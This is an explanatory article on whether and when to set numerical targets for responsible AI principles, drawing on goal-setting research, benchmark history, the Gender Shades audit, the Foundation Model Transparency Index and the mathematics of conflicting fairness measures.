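# Measurable targets for responsible AI: whether to set them, and when to wait

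## Principles, measures and targets

Responsible AI is the practice of designing, building and using artificial intelligence in ways that respect ethical values such as fairness, privacy and safety. The term covers both AI systems, such as a program that scores loan applicants, and the conduct of the organisations that make and use them. Since the mid-2010s, companies, governments and professional bodies have written these values into short lists of principles. A principle is a general statement of what AI should respect, such as that it should treat people fairly or that people should be able to find out how it reached a decision.

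A developer who accepts the principle that an AI system should be transparent still does not know how transparent it should be, to whom, or how anyone would check. One remedy is to set numerical targets for such principles and require developers to meet them, much as regulators limit the lead in drinking water. People disagree about whether this is possible for values like fairness or dignity, and about whether a field this young should try it yet.

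### How the principles spread

Most lists of AI principles date from the late 2010s. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) found 84 documents containing ethical principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them published after 2016. Private companies had issued 19 and government agencies 18; universities, professional associations, non-profit groups and international bodies had issued most of the rest. More than a third came from the United States and the United Kingdom. No African or South American country had issued its own. Public fears about lost jobs, misuse and biased decisions prompted much of this writing, although critics suspected some companies of publishing principles to avoid regulation.

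Jobin and colleagues drew eleven principles from the text of these documents. Researchers still use them as a reference list, as in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics* (2025), a study of which principles matter to AI users.

| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of the terms it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | explainability, interpretability, disclosure |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | non-discrimination, inclusion, redress |
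| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | safety, security, prevention |
| Responsibility | 60 | accountability, liability, integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | personal or private information |
| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | well-being, peace, common good |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | consent, choice, self-determination |
| Trust | 28 | trust |
| Sustainability | 14 | environment, energy |
| Dignity | 13 | dignity |
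| Solidarity | 6 | social security, cohesion |

Each of the first five principles appears in more than half of the documents, but none appears in all. These counts overstate the agreement because issuers used the same word for different demands. Under transparency, some wanted developers to disclose source code, while others asked for information about the data, the system's limitations or its possible impact. Data protection offices and non-profit groups tended to propose audits, whereas private companies tended to propose technical solutions. Few issuers defined responsibility, and issuers disagreed about whether developers, designers, institutions or the whole industry bears it. Some recommendations also conflict. Larger and more diverse datasets may reduce bias, but collecting them is hard to reconcile with giving individuals more control over their data. Jobin and colleagues concluded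 that several principles were not clearly connected to any requirement a developer could act on.

### From a principle to a target

Closing that gap takes a series of decisions. Suppose, for example, that a bank uses an AI system to decide on loans and has promised that the system will be transparent.

The bank must first decide what transparency means in this setting. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp (2025), in *Measuring the right thing*, separate a concept, which is general, from its conceptions, which are specific interpretations of it. They advise choosing among conceptions by asking what purpose the concept serves in context. For a refused applicant, the purpose of transparency is presumably to let them contest the decision or improve their chances next time. Publishing the source code would do little for that person. Refused applicants need to understand why the bank refused them, and this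 understanding is the construct, the property that someone wants to measure but cannot observe directly.

A measure is a rule that assigns a number to an observable feature of an AI system or of the work on it. Many researchers and companies call this a "metric." The bank might ask refused applicants to name the main reason for the refusal and record the share who get it right. It could instead count complaints or score the explanation letters for readability. Each of these measures might rank two systems differently. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp suggest breaking the chosen conception into its core attributes and combining them into a weighted composite. For the bank, that could mean one score for knowing the reason and another for knowing what to change before applying again.

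The next step is to set a threshold, the value of a measure that separates acceptable from unacceptable. The bank might choose 80%, which would be a judgement about how much misunderstanding is tolerable and could not be derived from the survey data. Older industries have made many such judgements. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, cite American aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation has two thresholds for the risk of death to a member of the public. The risk is unacceptable above one in ten thousand per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Between the two, operators must make the risk as low as is reasonably practicable.

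A threshold becomes a target when somebody expects a developer to reach it. It is a hard target if missing it has a consequence, such as a blocked release, a fine or lost pay. A bank that announces only that 72% of its refused applicants understood why they were refused has published a score, and readers must decide whether 72% is good. Developers report how a system performs in documents called model cards. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp point out that even if a model card lists figures exhaustively, someone must still decide which ones matter and whether the results are acceptable. Koessler and colleagues describe milder consequences, where a company that crosses a threshold must notify its board or run further tests, but crossing it does not determine whether the project goes ahead.

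The share of applicants who understand their refusal is an outcome measure, because it concerns what a system does or causes. The bank could also track the share of its AI systems that had a transparency review before release, which is a process measure because it concerns what the developer did. Process measures are usually easier to collect, and the developer has full control over them, but a bank could review every system and still have applicants who don't understand why they were refused. Outcome measures are closer to what people care about, but they may take months to collect and can change for reasons outside the developer's control, such as a change in who applies.

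How far to trust a measure of either kind depends on its reliability and construct validity. A measure is reliable to the degree that it gives the same result when repeated under the same conditions. If two surveys of similar applicants in the same month gave 80% and 55%, the bank's measure would be unreliable. Construct validity is the degree to which a measure captures the construct it is named after, and a perfectly reliable measure can lack it. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on research software, gives the example of GitHub stars, which users give to projects on a code-hosting site to bookmark them. Anyone can count the stars, but counting them does not establish whether they indicate scientific impact. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp describe a more harmful case, in which navigation apps optimised each driver's journey time but raised the average journey time and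 sent heavy traffic down residential streets.

Under Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, a measure tends to become less useful once it becomes a target. A bank that faces consequences for scoring below 80% on a customer survey may start to survey only the customers it expects to answer well.

Some principles do not get past the first step in this chain. Dignity and autonomy are soft properties, meaning ethical properties with no agreed unit or test, and Jobin and colleagues found that the guidelines left dignity essentially undefined. About 90% of the 791 measures that *Measuring What Matters* (2025) covers instead concern fairness, transparency, privacy or trust.

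### What practitioners said they lacked

Employees who had to apply the principles inside companies noticed the missing steps early. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations, mostly in late 2019, whose roles affected AI products. Eleven did their responsible AI work voluntarily, outside their official jobs. A majority said that one of their biggest challenges was the lack of metrics that capture the true impact of this work. Their employers measured clicks, new users, departing customers and above all revenue, so the interviewees tried to describe their work in those terms. Some argued, for instance, that fixing a problem before launch costs much less than fixing it afterwards. Without better measures, they struggled to show that their work mattered or to get credit for it in performance reviews.

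Some of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed thought inappropriate and misleading metrics were a bigger threat than having none, and several doubted that predefined quantitative metrics could resolve problems that keep changing. Yet when asked about an ideal future, interviewees described companies that would write responsible AI into product teams' key performance indicators, the figures by which a company judges whether a team has succeeded. Performance reviews at these companies would also give weight to qualitative work. A few interviewees said their organisations already had some framework of metrics for assessing the risks of their products.

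The researchers recruited through contacts and referrals, and 21 of the 26 interviewees were in the United States, so the proportions are weak evidence about the industry at large. The interviewees' main complaint was that they lacked measures of their own work's success, which differ from measures of whether a system is fair or transparent. A company could have excellent statistics on its systems and still have no way to credit the team that improved them.

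*Putting Responsible AI Into Practice*, an MIT Sloan Management Review article based on 24 interviews, contains a similar finding. Most of the companies acted on responsible AI only under outside pressure, such as bad publicity or legal risk, and the article attributes this partly to a lack of metrics for success. It sorts practices into the same three stages as Rakova and colleagues, from prevalent to aspirational, and probably draws on the same project, so it adds little independent support.

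Khan, Badshah and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics of AI*, reviewed 27 studies and found that the main barriers to responsible AI were a lack of ethical knowledge and the vagueness of the principles. A team cannot measure its progress towards transparency until it has decided which kind of transparency it wants. Khan and colleagues also cite an experiment by McNamara and colleagues, which found that the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, had no effect on software developers' decisions. That result counts against relying on written principles alone, but it does not show that measurable targets would have worked better.

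According to *The Quest for Reliable Metrics of Responsible AI* (2025), quantification is an important part of regulation, but discussions of AI policy often leave out evaluation metrics.

### Three positions on timing

People who accept that numbers could help still disagree about when to attach consequences to them.

Some people want to set targets now and correct them later, because they expect the first targets to contain errors and think using them is the quickest way to find those errors. A 2023 paper from the IEEE, the engineers' professional association, leans towards this view. Its contributors recommend that organisations define "responsible" at the start of design and make themselves accountable to a wider set of performance indicators, according to ANSI's *IEEE Publishes Paper Prioritizing People and Planet* (2023). A supporting reason, given in *Towards Measurement Theory for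 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is that enforcing ethical guidelines requires expressing the concepts as numbers, or at least in a form that allows ranking.

Others argue that a field should postpone numerical targets until its concepts and practices have matured. The premise that responsible AI is still immature has wide support. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Maturity Model* (2023), a guide to how organisations develop in this area, describes the field as "not yet mature" and treats assessing a team's current level as less important than seeing what higher levels look like. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) judges that current approaches to measuring AI risk generally lack standardisation, repeatability and precision. Neither document recommends postponing targets. Advocates of waiting draw that conclusion themselves, arguing that a premature number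 may fix a poor definition in place.

A third group would measure now and attach consequences later. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a rule that requires nutrition labels concerns process. Casper and colleagues accept that limited scientific understanding can justify postponing substantive rules, but they see it as a reason to adopt process rules at once, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that companies should start experimenting with risk thresholds for the most capable AI systems and let them inform decisions, then rely on them more heavily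 if risk estimates improve. Reporting on responsible AI also needs to improve. *Ten Insights From Other Domains That Inform Responsible AI Frameworks* (Allison-Hope, Kelley and colleagues, 2025) compares its history of less than five years with more than a century of financial reporting by companies, and calls for figures to be published with the explanation that gives them meaning. This third position still allows some hard targets from the start, since a legal duty to report can carry a penalty for failing to report, whatever the figures are.

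## What numbers do to the people who build AI

All three positions on timing assume that a numerical target changes what developers do. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *Making Responsible AI the Norm rather than the Exception* (2021), a report for a US government commission, gives one reason to expect this. Without measurable outcomes, staff may see responsible AI as a huge and unsolvable problem and burn out or stop paying attention. The institute offered this as practical advice and did not test it.

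Controlled experiments on responsible AI targets are hard to find. The closest evidence comes from psychologists who gave people goals for other kinds of work, from the history of machine learning, and from two projects that published scores for named AI companies.

### Goals and effort

In *Building a Practically Useful Theory of Goal Setting and Task Motivation* (2002), the psychologists Edwin Locke and Gary Latham summarised experiments in which some people received a specific, difficult goal and others were told only to do their best. The people with specific goals performed better, with effect sizes between 0.42 and 0.80 across several meta-analyses. An effect size here is the difference between the two groups' average performance divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. At 0.42, the average person with a specific goal outperforms about 66% of the people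 without one, and at 0.80, about 79%.

An early field study shows how large the change can be. *The "Practical Significance" of Locke's Theory of Goal Setting* (Latham and Baldes, 1975) describes a logging company whose truck drivers were loading their trucks to about 60% of the legal weight limit. The company set a goal of 94%, and within a few months the average load had risen to about 90%. In this report's terms, the goal was a target but not a hard one, because the drivers received praise but no money for reaching it, and the company promised not to punish them if their loads fell again.

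Locke and Latham describe four effects of goals. A goal directs attention towards work that contributes to it and away from other work, which is a problem if the other work also matters. It increases effort and makes people persist longer. It also leads people to use what they know about the task or look for new strategies. For a bank that wants 80% of refused loan applicants to understand the decision, the first three effects would mean more staff time on explanation letters. The fourth matters most if nobody at the bank yet knows how to write a letter that applicants understand.

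Goals help less on complicated work. *Task Complexity as a Moderator of Goal Effects* (Wood, Mento and Locke, 1987) combined the results of 125 studies and found an effect size of 0.76 for the easiest tasks, such as reaction-time tests and brainstorming, and 0.42 for the most complex, including business simulations and scientific and engineering work. The smaller effect is still a clear benefit, and AI development is more like the complex tasks.

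### When people do not yet know how

A difficult goal can make people perform worse on tasks they are still learning. Kanfer and Ackerman (1989), in *Motivation and Cognitive Abilities*, ran three experiments in which 1,010 US Air Force trainees learned a simulation of air traffic control. Trainees given a difficult performance goal while they were still working out the rules did worse than trainees who were trying to do their best. Goals set later in practice helped. Kanfer and Ackerman's explanation is that beginners need all of their limited attention to understand the task, and monitoring progress towards a goal uses some of it up.

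Later experiments changed the type of goal instead of its timing. A performance goal specifies a result to reach, while a learning goal specifies a number of methods to find or skills to acquire. In *The Effect of Learning Versus Outcome Goals on a Simple Versus a Complex Task* (Winters and Latham, 1996), students drew up class schedules under simple or complicated rules. They did best with a performance goal when the rules were simple and with a learning goal when the rules were complicated. In *The Effect of Distal Learning, Outcome, and Proximal Goals on a Moderately Complex Task* (Seijts and Latham, 2001), 96 participants did a similar scheduling task, and those trying to do their best outperformed those with a specific, difficult performance goal.

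In *Goal Setting and Goal Orientation* (2004), Seijts, Latham and colleagues had 170 students run a simulated mobile phone company. They told one group to reach a market share of 21%, another to find and use at least six strategies for raising market share, and a third to do its best. The students told to find strategies reached almost twice the market share of those given the 21% target, who did no better than those told to do their best.

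These results suggest asking, before setting a target, whether the team already knows how to reach it. Engineers know how to encrypt customer records, so a performance goal for encryption should work much as it did for the truck drivers. Few teams know how to make a complicated model's decisions understandable to the people it affects. For them, "test six ways of explaining a refusal by June" may produce better explanations than "reach 80% by June". Both targets are numerical, but the first is for process and the second is for outcome. The team would still need some outcome measure to find out which of the six explanations worked.

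The experiments are a limited guide to AI companies. The learning-goal studies mostly used students working alone for an hour or two, whereas developers work in teams for months and can learn along the way. A performance goal that distracts a beginner on the first afternoon might do no harm over a year. The students also had no reason to pretend, but a company team under pressure could list six strategies without seriously trying any of them. Most of the evidence about targets inside AI companies is the companies' own testimony, such as Anthropic's claim that its safety policy forced internal progress.

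### Benchmarks and the direction of research

Benchmarks have given machine-learning researchers shared numerical goals for decades. A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers train their models on other data, run them on the test problems and compare scores. ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was the most famous benchmark of the 2010s, and researchers who competed on it developed many of the methods behind modern image recognition.

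Some people concluded that anyone who wants researchers to work on a neglected problem should build a benchmark for it. Safety research was a natural candidate because it long had few benchmarks, while most of machine learning had many. The Center for AI Safety's *Devising ML Metrics*, which Dan Hendrycks drafted with Thomas Woodside in 2022, argues that metrics drive the field, so people who want to influence it must define metrics that track progress on the problems they care about. Once researchers can detect small improvements, they can build on one another's work step by step.

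Most of the document is advice on getting researchers to use a benchmark. The benchmark should contain at least a few thousand test examples, so that a 1% improvement shows up reliably. It should report one overall number, because researchers are unlikely to remember or publish a dozen. Current systems should score badly on it, since a score of 90% suggests that little work remains. Scoring should not require human judges, who are expensive and slow to recruit. Designers should avoid revising the benchmark often, so that scores from different years stay comparable. The Center for AI Safety warns that a serious weakness in any one respect can leave a benchmark with no impact.

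Much of this advice is hard to follow for the principles of responsible AI. A test of whether refused applicants understand a bank's decision needs real applicants, and combining fairness, privacy and transparency into one number hides the conflicts between them. If researchers prefer problems that a computer can score easily, benchmarks may draw effort towards the principles that suit automatic scoring. The document describes turning a vague idea into a number as the hard part of the work. It recommends collecting the phrases that researchers use for the idea and checking how many of them a proposed test covers. The advice draws on experience, as Hendrycks built several widely used benchmarks, but the document does not compare fields that had benchmarks with similar fields that did not.

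Moritz Hardt, writing for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, defends benchmarks while accepting nearly all of their critics' objections. He agrees that benchmarks narrow research, invite gaming, reproduce social biases and give large companies an advantage. He also notes that the statistical theory meant to justify benchmarks required keeping the test data locked away, but researchers ignored this and put the data on the internet. Still, he argues that if progress in AI is real, benchmarks must in some sense have worked.

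His explanation is that benchmarks rank models reliably even though the scores do not carry over from one dataset to another. Models that did well on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten categories, mostly kept their order on the much larger ImageNet. Researchers then built a dataset called ImageNot from noisy web images, making it as different from ImageNet as they could in everything but size. They trained the main ImageNet-era model designs on it from scratch, and the designs ranked in the same order. Accuracy changed even between similar datasets.

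A target that sets a threshold depends on the score itself, not only on how systems rank. A bank can use a ranking to see which of two explanation systems is better, but not whether 80% on a test means that 80% of real applicants will understand the explanations. The history of benchmarks therefore supports publishing comparisons more than it supports setting pass marks.

Even the rankings have become less dependable with language models. Developers train these models on huge quantities of web text, so one model may beat another because its training data resembled the test more closely. Hardt proposes giving every model the same task-specific training before the comparison. In benchmarks that combine many tasks, adding a weak model can also change the order of the strongest ones. Using one model to grade another does not solve these problems, because models are biased in their own favour.

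It is also hard to tell how much of the progress came from benchmarks. Image recognition had commercial demand, faster chips and large amounts of data as well as ImageNet. Hardt himself calls the success of benchmarks an observation made in hindsight. Researchers could also ignore benchmarks that did not interest them, and they chose to compete on others for publications and prestige. A developer who has to meet a fairness target may have neither motive.

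### Naming companies with high error rates

An audit of commercial software gives more direct evidence about fairness. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested three services that guessed whether a face in a photograph was male or female. Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) sold these services to other developers for use in their own products. The test photographs showed members of parliament from countries chosen to make the set fairly balanced by gender and skin type. The services made few mistakes on lighter-skinned men and many on darker-skinned women.

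Buolamwini and Gebru ran the tests in May 2017 and sent the paper to the companies in December, without the company names. In February 2018 they published the results with the names, along with a video and a website, and the *New York Times* covered the story. For *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 to see what had changed, and added two companies, Amazon and Kairos.

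| Company | Named in the first audit | Overall error, May 2017 | Overall error, August 2018 | Error on darker-skinned women, May 2017 | Error on darker-skinned women, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5% |
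| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of receiving the paper. IBM took 66 days, Microsoft 189 and Megvii 190. Error rates fell most for darker-skinned women, by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. The companies could not have trained their systems on the test photographs, because they did not have them. But they knew which groups the audit had examined and could have collected similar photographs.

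In August 2018 Amazon and Kairos still had error rates similar to those the named companies had a year earlier. Raji and Buolamwini credit the design of the audit for some of the difference. An independent group named several competitors at once, so when one improved, the others had a reason to follow.

The comparison is suggestive, but it is much weaker evidence than an experiment. Nobody had tested Amazon or Kairos in 2017, so their services may have improved just as much from a worse start. The researchers also did not assign companies to the two groups at random. They picked the original three partly for their market share, Amazon because police were using its software, and Kairos because it had responded publicly to the first audit. Kairos clearly knew about the problem, and its high error rate suggests that knowing was not enough to fix it, though the company may have had less time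 or money.

The named companies might also have released better versions without the audit. The largest gains came in the groups where the audit had found the highest error rates, which is some evidence against this, but those groups also had the most room to improve. Error rates for lighter-skinned men were close to zero from the start and fell by no more than 0.3 points.

If the audit did cause the improvement, it did so without a numerical target. Buolamwini and Gebru set no threshold, and no company faced a fine. The companies faced a published comparison, press coverage that named them, and an accusation that many readers would have found shameful. The audit cannot show how much the numbers contributed, or whether a vivid description of the same failures would have worked as well. It also concerned errors that engineers could reduce with better training data and testing. In the terms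 of the goal-setting experiments, the companies probably already knew how to do the task.

### Three years of transparency scores

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is a longer-running attempt to influence companies by publishing scores. Researchers at Stanford and other universities started it in 2023. It covers companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. The researchers ask 100 yes-or-no questions about what a company discloses, such as whether it publishes how much energy training used or its policy on deleting user data. The company gets one point for each adequate disclosure.

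| | October 2023 | May 2024 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies scored | 10 | 14 | 13 |
| Average score | 37 | 58 | 41 |
| Highest score | 54 | 85 | 95 |
| Who compiled the information | The researchers | The companies | The companies (7) or the researchers (6) |
| Questions | Original 100 | Same 100 | 9 of the 100 unchanged |

The first follow-up, *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, was encouraging. The average score had risen 21 points in about six months. According to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), companies had made new information public on an average of 16.6 questions, and some had set up internal procedures for answering the questions. Several disclosed for the first time how much computation they had used in training.

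However, the researchers had also changed their method. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves, while in 2024 they asked companies to submit reports. A company could now gain a point by disclosing something it had never thought to publish, and several did so by clarifying that they had not used human labour to create training data. The index did bring out this new information, but it is weaker evidence that companies had become more open in general.

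In 2025 the average score fell by 17 points, to 40.69. The project's own summary, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), notes that this is still about four points above the first edition's average. The researchers had replaced or revised 91 of the questions, often to make them stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing a language model's capabilities as loosely as "text generation", but now it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained for. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* takes the change of criteria into account when it reports the fall, though its title does not mention the change.

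The set of companies also changed. Five companies, with an average score of a little over 60, left the index after 2024. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI joined it, and they averaged about 22. Based on the published scores, the nine companies in both editions averaged about 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025. So roughly a third of the fall in the overall average came from companies that stayed in the index, and the stricter questions may account for some of that.

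Companies also put less work into the index. Of the companies the researchers contacted, 74% agreed to submit a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. One that declined said its team was too busy. The researchers compiled reports for six companies that submitted none, and these scored on average about half as much as the reports companies wrote themselves. Part of the gap exists because outsiders cannot find unpublished information, such as how a company organises its model-building teams. Wan and colleagues suspect that companies unwilling to write a report are also less transparent in general. The scores therefore partly reflect how much effort a company puts into the index.

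Some disclosures did disappear, regardless of the scoring rules. AI21 Labs published the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025. OpenAI stopped naming its computing provider, and Meta stopped reporting how many chips it used. These examples are better evidence of a decline than the averages, although they involve different models in different years.

Individual companies' scores also changed far more than the average did, and in both directions. IBM rose from 64 to 95 and Writer, a company that sells AI to businesses, from 56 to 72. Meta fell from 60 to 31 and the French company Mistral from 55 to 18. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta and OpenAI ranked first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. If publishing scores put steady pressure on every company, the scores should have moved more closely together. Stanford HAI concludes that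 disclosure depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritise it.

That choice may depend partly on a company's customers. The three highest scorers in 2025 sell mainly to other businesses, which take on legal and practical risks when they build a model into their products and so want to know how it was made. IBM advertises its openness about this. The large companies Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that these companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one. If so, a ranking would discourage the worst practices more than it encouraged the best, although xAI and Midjourney still scored only 14.

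In 2025 companies scored an average of 15% for disclosing the properties of their training data, and none adequately reported how far that data overlapped with the tests they used to demonstrate their models' abilities. Companies have strong reasons to keep quiet about training data while copyright holders are suing them. Google cited trade secrets for withholding its computing figures, and Anthropic cited competitive advantage on 27 questions. But every company published its terms of use, which also help it in court.

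Where disclosure took little effort, contact with the researchers did seem to change companies' behaviour. After receiving their provisional scores in 2025, companies corrected or added to their answers on an average of 18.9 questions, and their scores rose by almost ten points. Eight of the 13 now describe how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues attribute some of these disclosures to the index. These changes are probably the best evidence that the scores themselves had an effect, because they came within weeks and in direct response to particular questions. But some of the gains came from clarifying existing practice, and the higher scores do not show that a company would keep disclosing the same information the following year.

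The index has no comparison group, because nobody privately scored similar companies to see how they would behave without publication. The industry was also changing quickly, with more competition and more lawsuits. Transparency might have fallen further without the index, or followed the same path. The face-analysis audit had two unnamed companies for comparison, but measured each only once. Neither project can separate the effect of having a number from the effect of the publicity around it. They also didn't test a hard target, since neither set a threshold with a penalty.

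## Turning fairness into a number

The face-analysis audit measured fairness by comparing error rates between groups of people. Researchers have defined dozens of other fairness measures, so a company that wants a numerical target for fairness can choose an existing measure. The choice matters because the same system can do well on one measure and badly on another.

Suppose a company uses an AI tool to screen job applicants. Groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, and 500 people in group A and 200 in group B are qualified. The tool selects 500 people from group A, of whom 400 are qualified, and 200 from group B, of whom 160 are qualified. Assume for now that the company can find out afterwards who was qualified.

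### Counting selections

The simplest measures ignore qualifications. A group's selection rate is the share of its applicants that the tool selects, which is 50% for group A and 20% for group B. The impact ratio is the lower rate divided by the higher one, here 0.4. An impact ratio of 1 means both groups have the same selection rate, which researchers call statistical parity.

The best-known threshold for the impact ratio is the four-fifths rule, which comes from hiring guidelines that US federal agencies adopted in 1978. According to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC, 2024), agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of "adverse impact" on the group with the lower rate. They can still find adverse impact above 0.8 if the gap is both statistically and practically significant, and they may disregard a larger gap if it is based on only a few applicants.

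The four-fifths rule works more like a trigger for further tests than a hard target. An employer with a ratio of 0.4 has not automatically broken the guidelines, but it has to show that its selection procedure is valid, for example with data linking the tool's scores to job performance. It should also look for an equally valid procedure with less adverse impact.

An employer needs only a head count to calculate the ratio, but it can raise the ratio without treating anyone better. Suppose the company's advertisements discouraged half of the 800 unqualified people in group B from applying. The tool would then select about 180 of the group's 600 remaining applicants, or 30%. The impact ratio would rise from 0.4 to 0.6, even though the company would select fewer people from group B. Under the guidelines, agencies may find adverse impact even when the ratio is above the threshold if an employer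 has discouraged one group from applying. They may also excuse a low ratio if special recruiting brought in an unusual mix of applicants.

The US government is now withdrawing the rule. In June 2026 the Justice Department concluded that the 1978 guidelines are unlawful because they encourage employers to take race into account, and the Office of Personnel Management then removed references to them from its federal hiring regulations. In December the EEOC approved a final rule rescinding them, according to SHRM's *EEOC Rescinds Longstanding Employee Selection Guidelines* (2026). But employers can still be liable under the Civil Rights Act for practices that have a disparate impact, as TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule* points out, and New York City's law on auditing hiring software also uses impact ratios. The ratio will therefore probably stay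 in use after the federal threshold is gone.

### Counting mistakes

Other measures compare the tool's decisions with the applicants' qualifications. The false negative rate, or miss rate, is the share of qualified applicants that the tool rejects. The false positive rate is the share of unqualified applicants that it selects. Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of selected applicants who are qualified.

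The screening tool has a precision of 80% and a miss rate of 20% in both groups. A manager can therefore trust its selections from either group equally, and qualified applicants in both groups have the same chance of being selected. But the false positive rates differ. The tool selects 100 of the 500 unqualified people in group A, or 20%, but only 40 of the 800 in group B, or 5%.

The company could select more people from group B, either to match group A's false positive rate or to meet the four-fifths rule. This table shows what happens if it does not change its selections from group A.

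| | Group A | Group B now | Group B with group A's error rates | Group B under the four-fifths rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People selected | 500 | 200 | 320 | 400 |
| Qualified people selected | 400 | 160 | 160 | 200 at most |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 50% | 50% at most |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% | 20% | 0% at least |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% | 20% | 25% at least |
| Impact ratio | | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.8 |

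Group B has only 200 qualified applicants, so if the company selects 400 people from that group, at least half of them must be unqualified, however good the tool is. If it added 200 people at random from those the tool had rejected, about ten of them would be qualified and precision would fall to 42.5%. The company could instead meet the rule by cutting group A's selections to 250, but it would then reject at least half of group A's qualified applicants.

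### Why the measures conflict

These conflicts come from mathematics, not poor engineering. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation connects precision and both error rates to the base rate, the share of a group that is qualified.

Write p for the base rate, PPV for precision, FNR for the miss rate and FPR for the false positive rate. In a group of N people, pN are qualified, and the tool selects (1 − FNR) × pN of them. For every qualified person it selects, it also selects (1 − PPV)/PPV unqualified people. At 80% precision, for instance, that is 0.2/0.8, or one unqualified person for every four qualified ones. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of unqualified people selected, and dividing by the (1 − p)N unqualified people in the group gives the false positive rate:

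FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 20%. For group B it is 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8, or 5%. The last two factors are the same for both groups, so the difference comes only from the base rates. When base rates differ, a tool can equalise all three measures only if it never selects an unqualified person, which makes the middle factor zero.

The same arithmetic limits the impact ratio. A group's selection rate equals p × (1 − FNR)/PPV, so if two groups have the same precision and miss rate, their impact ratio is the ratio of their base rates. In the example, that is 20% divided by 50%, or 0.4. A tool with the same precision and miss rate in both groups can meet the four-fifths rule only if the lower base rate is at least four-fifths of the higher one.

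Chouldechova was trying to explain a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated black defendants as high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. Its developer, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk rating was about equally precise for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data they were arguing about, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. If precision and miss rates were equal for both groups, the equation would give black defendants a false positive rate about 1.6 times that of white defendants. The actual gap was larger because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of the black defendants who reoffended than of the white defendants who did.

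Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related theorem for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They considered three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: of the people in each group who get a score of 70%, about 70% should turn out to be qualified.
- Balance for the positive class: qualified people should have the same average score in both groups.
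- Balance for the negative class: unqualified people should have the same average score in both groups.

A tool can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or if it predicts perfectly. Let p be the share of a group that is qualified, x the average score of qualified people, and y the average score of unqualified people. Calibration means that a group's scores add up to its number of qualified people, so px + (1 − p)y = p, or y = p/(1 − p) × (1 − x). This gives y = 1 − x for group A and y = 0.25 × (1 − x) for group B. The same x and y can satisfy both equations only if x is 1 and y is 0, which means the tool predicts perfectly.

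The theorem applies no matter how the scores are produced, including by human judgement. A recruiter who read all 2,000 applications and estimated each person's chances would face the same conflict, even if nobody ever calculated the figures.

### What the label "qualified" measures

So far we have assumed that the company knows who is qualified. In practice it relies on a stand-in label, such as a manager's rating or whether an employee stayed for a year. It also sees the work only of people it hires, so it cannot directly count the qualified people it turned away.

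A biased label can make an unfair tool look fair. Suppose "qualified" means a manager would rate the person's work as good, and managers fail to recognise a third of the good workers in group B. Then 300 people in group B could do the job well, but only 200 are labelled qualified. If the tool treats the other 100 like everyone else without the label, it selects about five of them. In total it selects 165 of the 300, so its true miss rate is 45%, while the company still measures 20%. Precision and both error rates depend on the label, so none of them would reveal the problem. The impact ratio does not use the label, and a ratio of 0.4 would at least give someone a reason to investigate.

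The COMPAS dispute has the same weakness. Kleinberg and colleagues describe such tools as measuring reoffending by future arrest, but not everyone who commits a crime gets arrested. If police watch one group more closely, its base rate will look higher even if both groups behave alike. Part of the conflict between fairness measures may therefore come from the data, and correcting the label could reduce that conflict.

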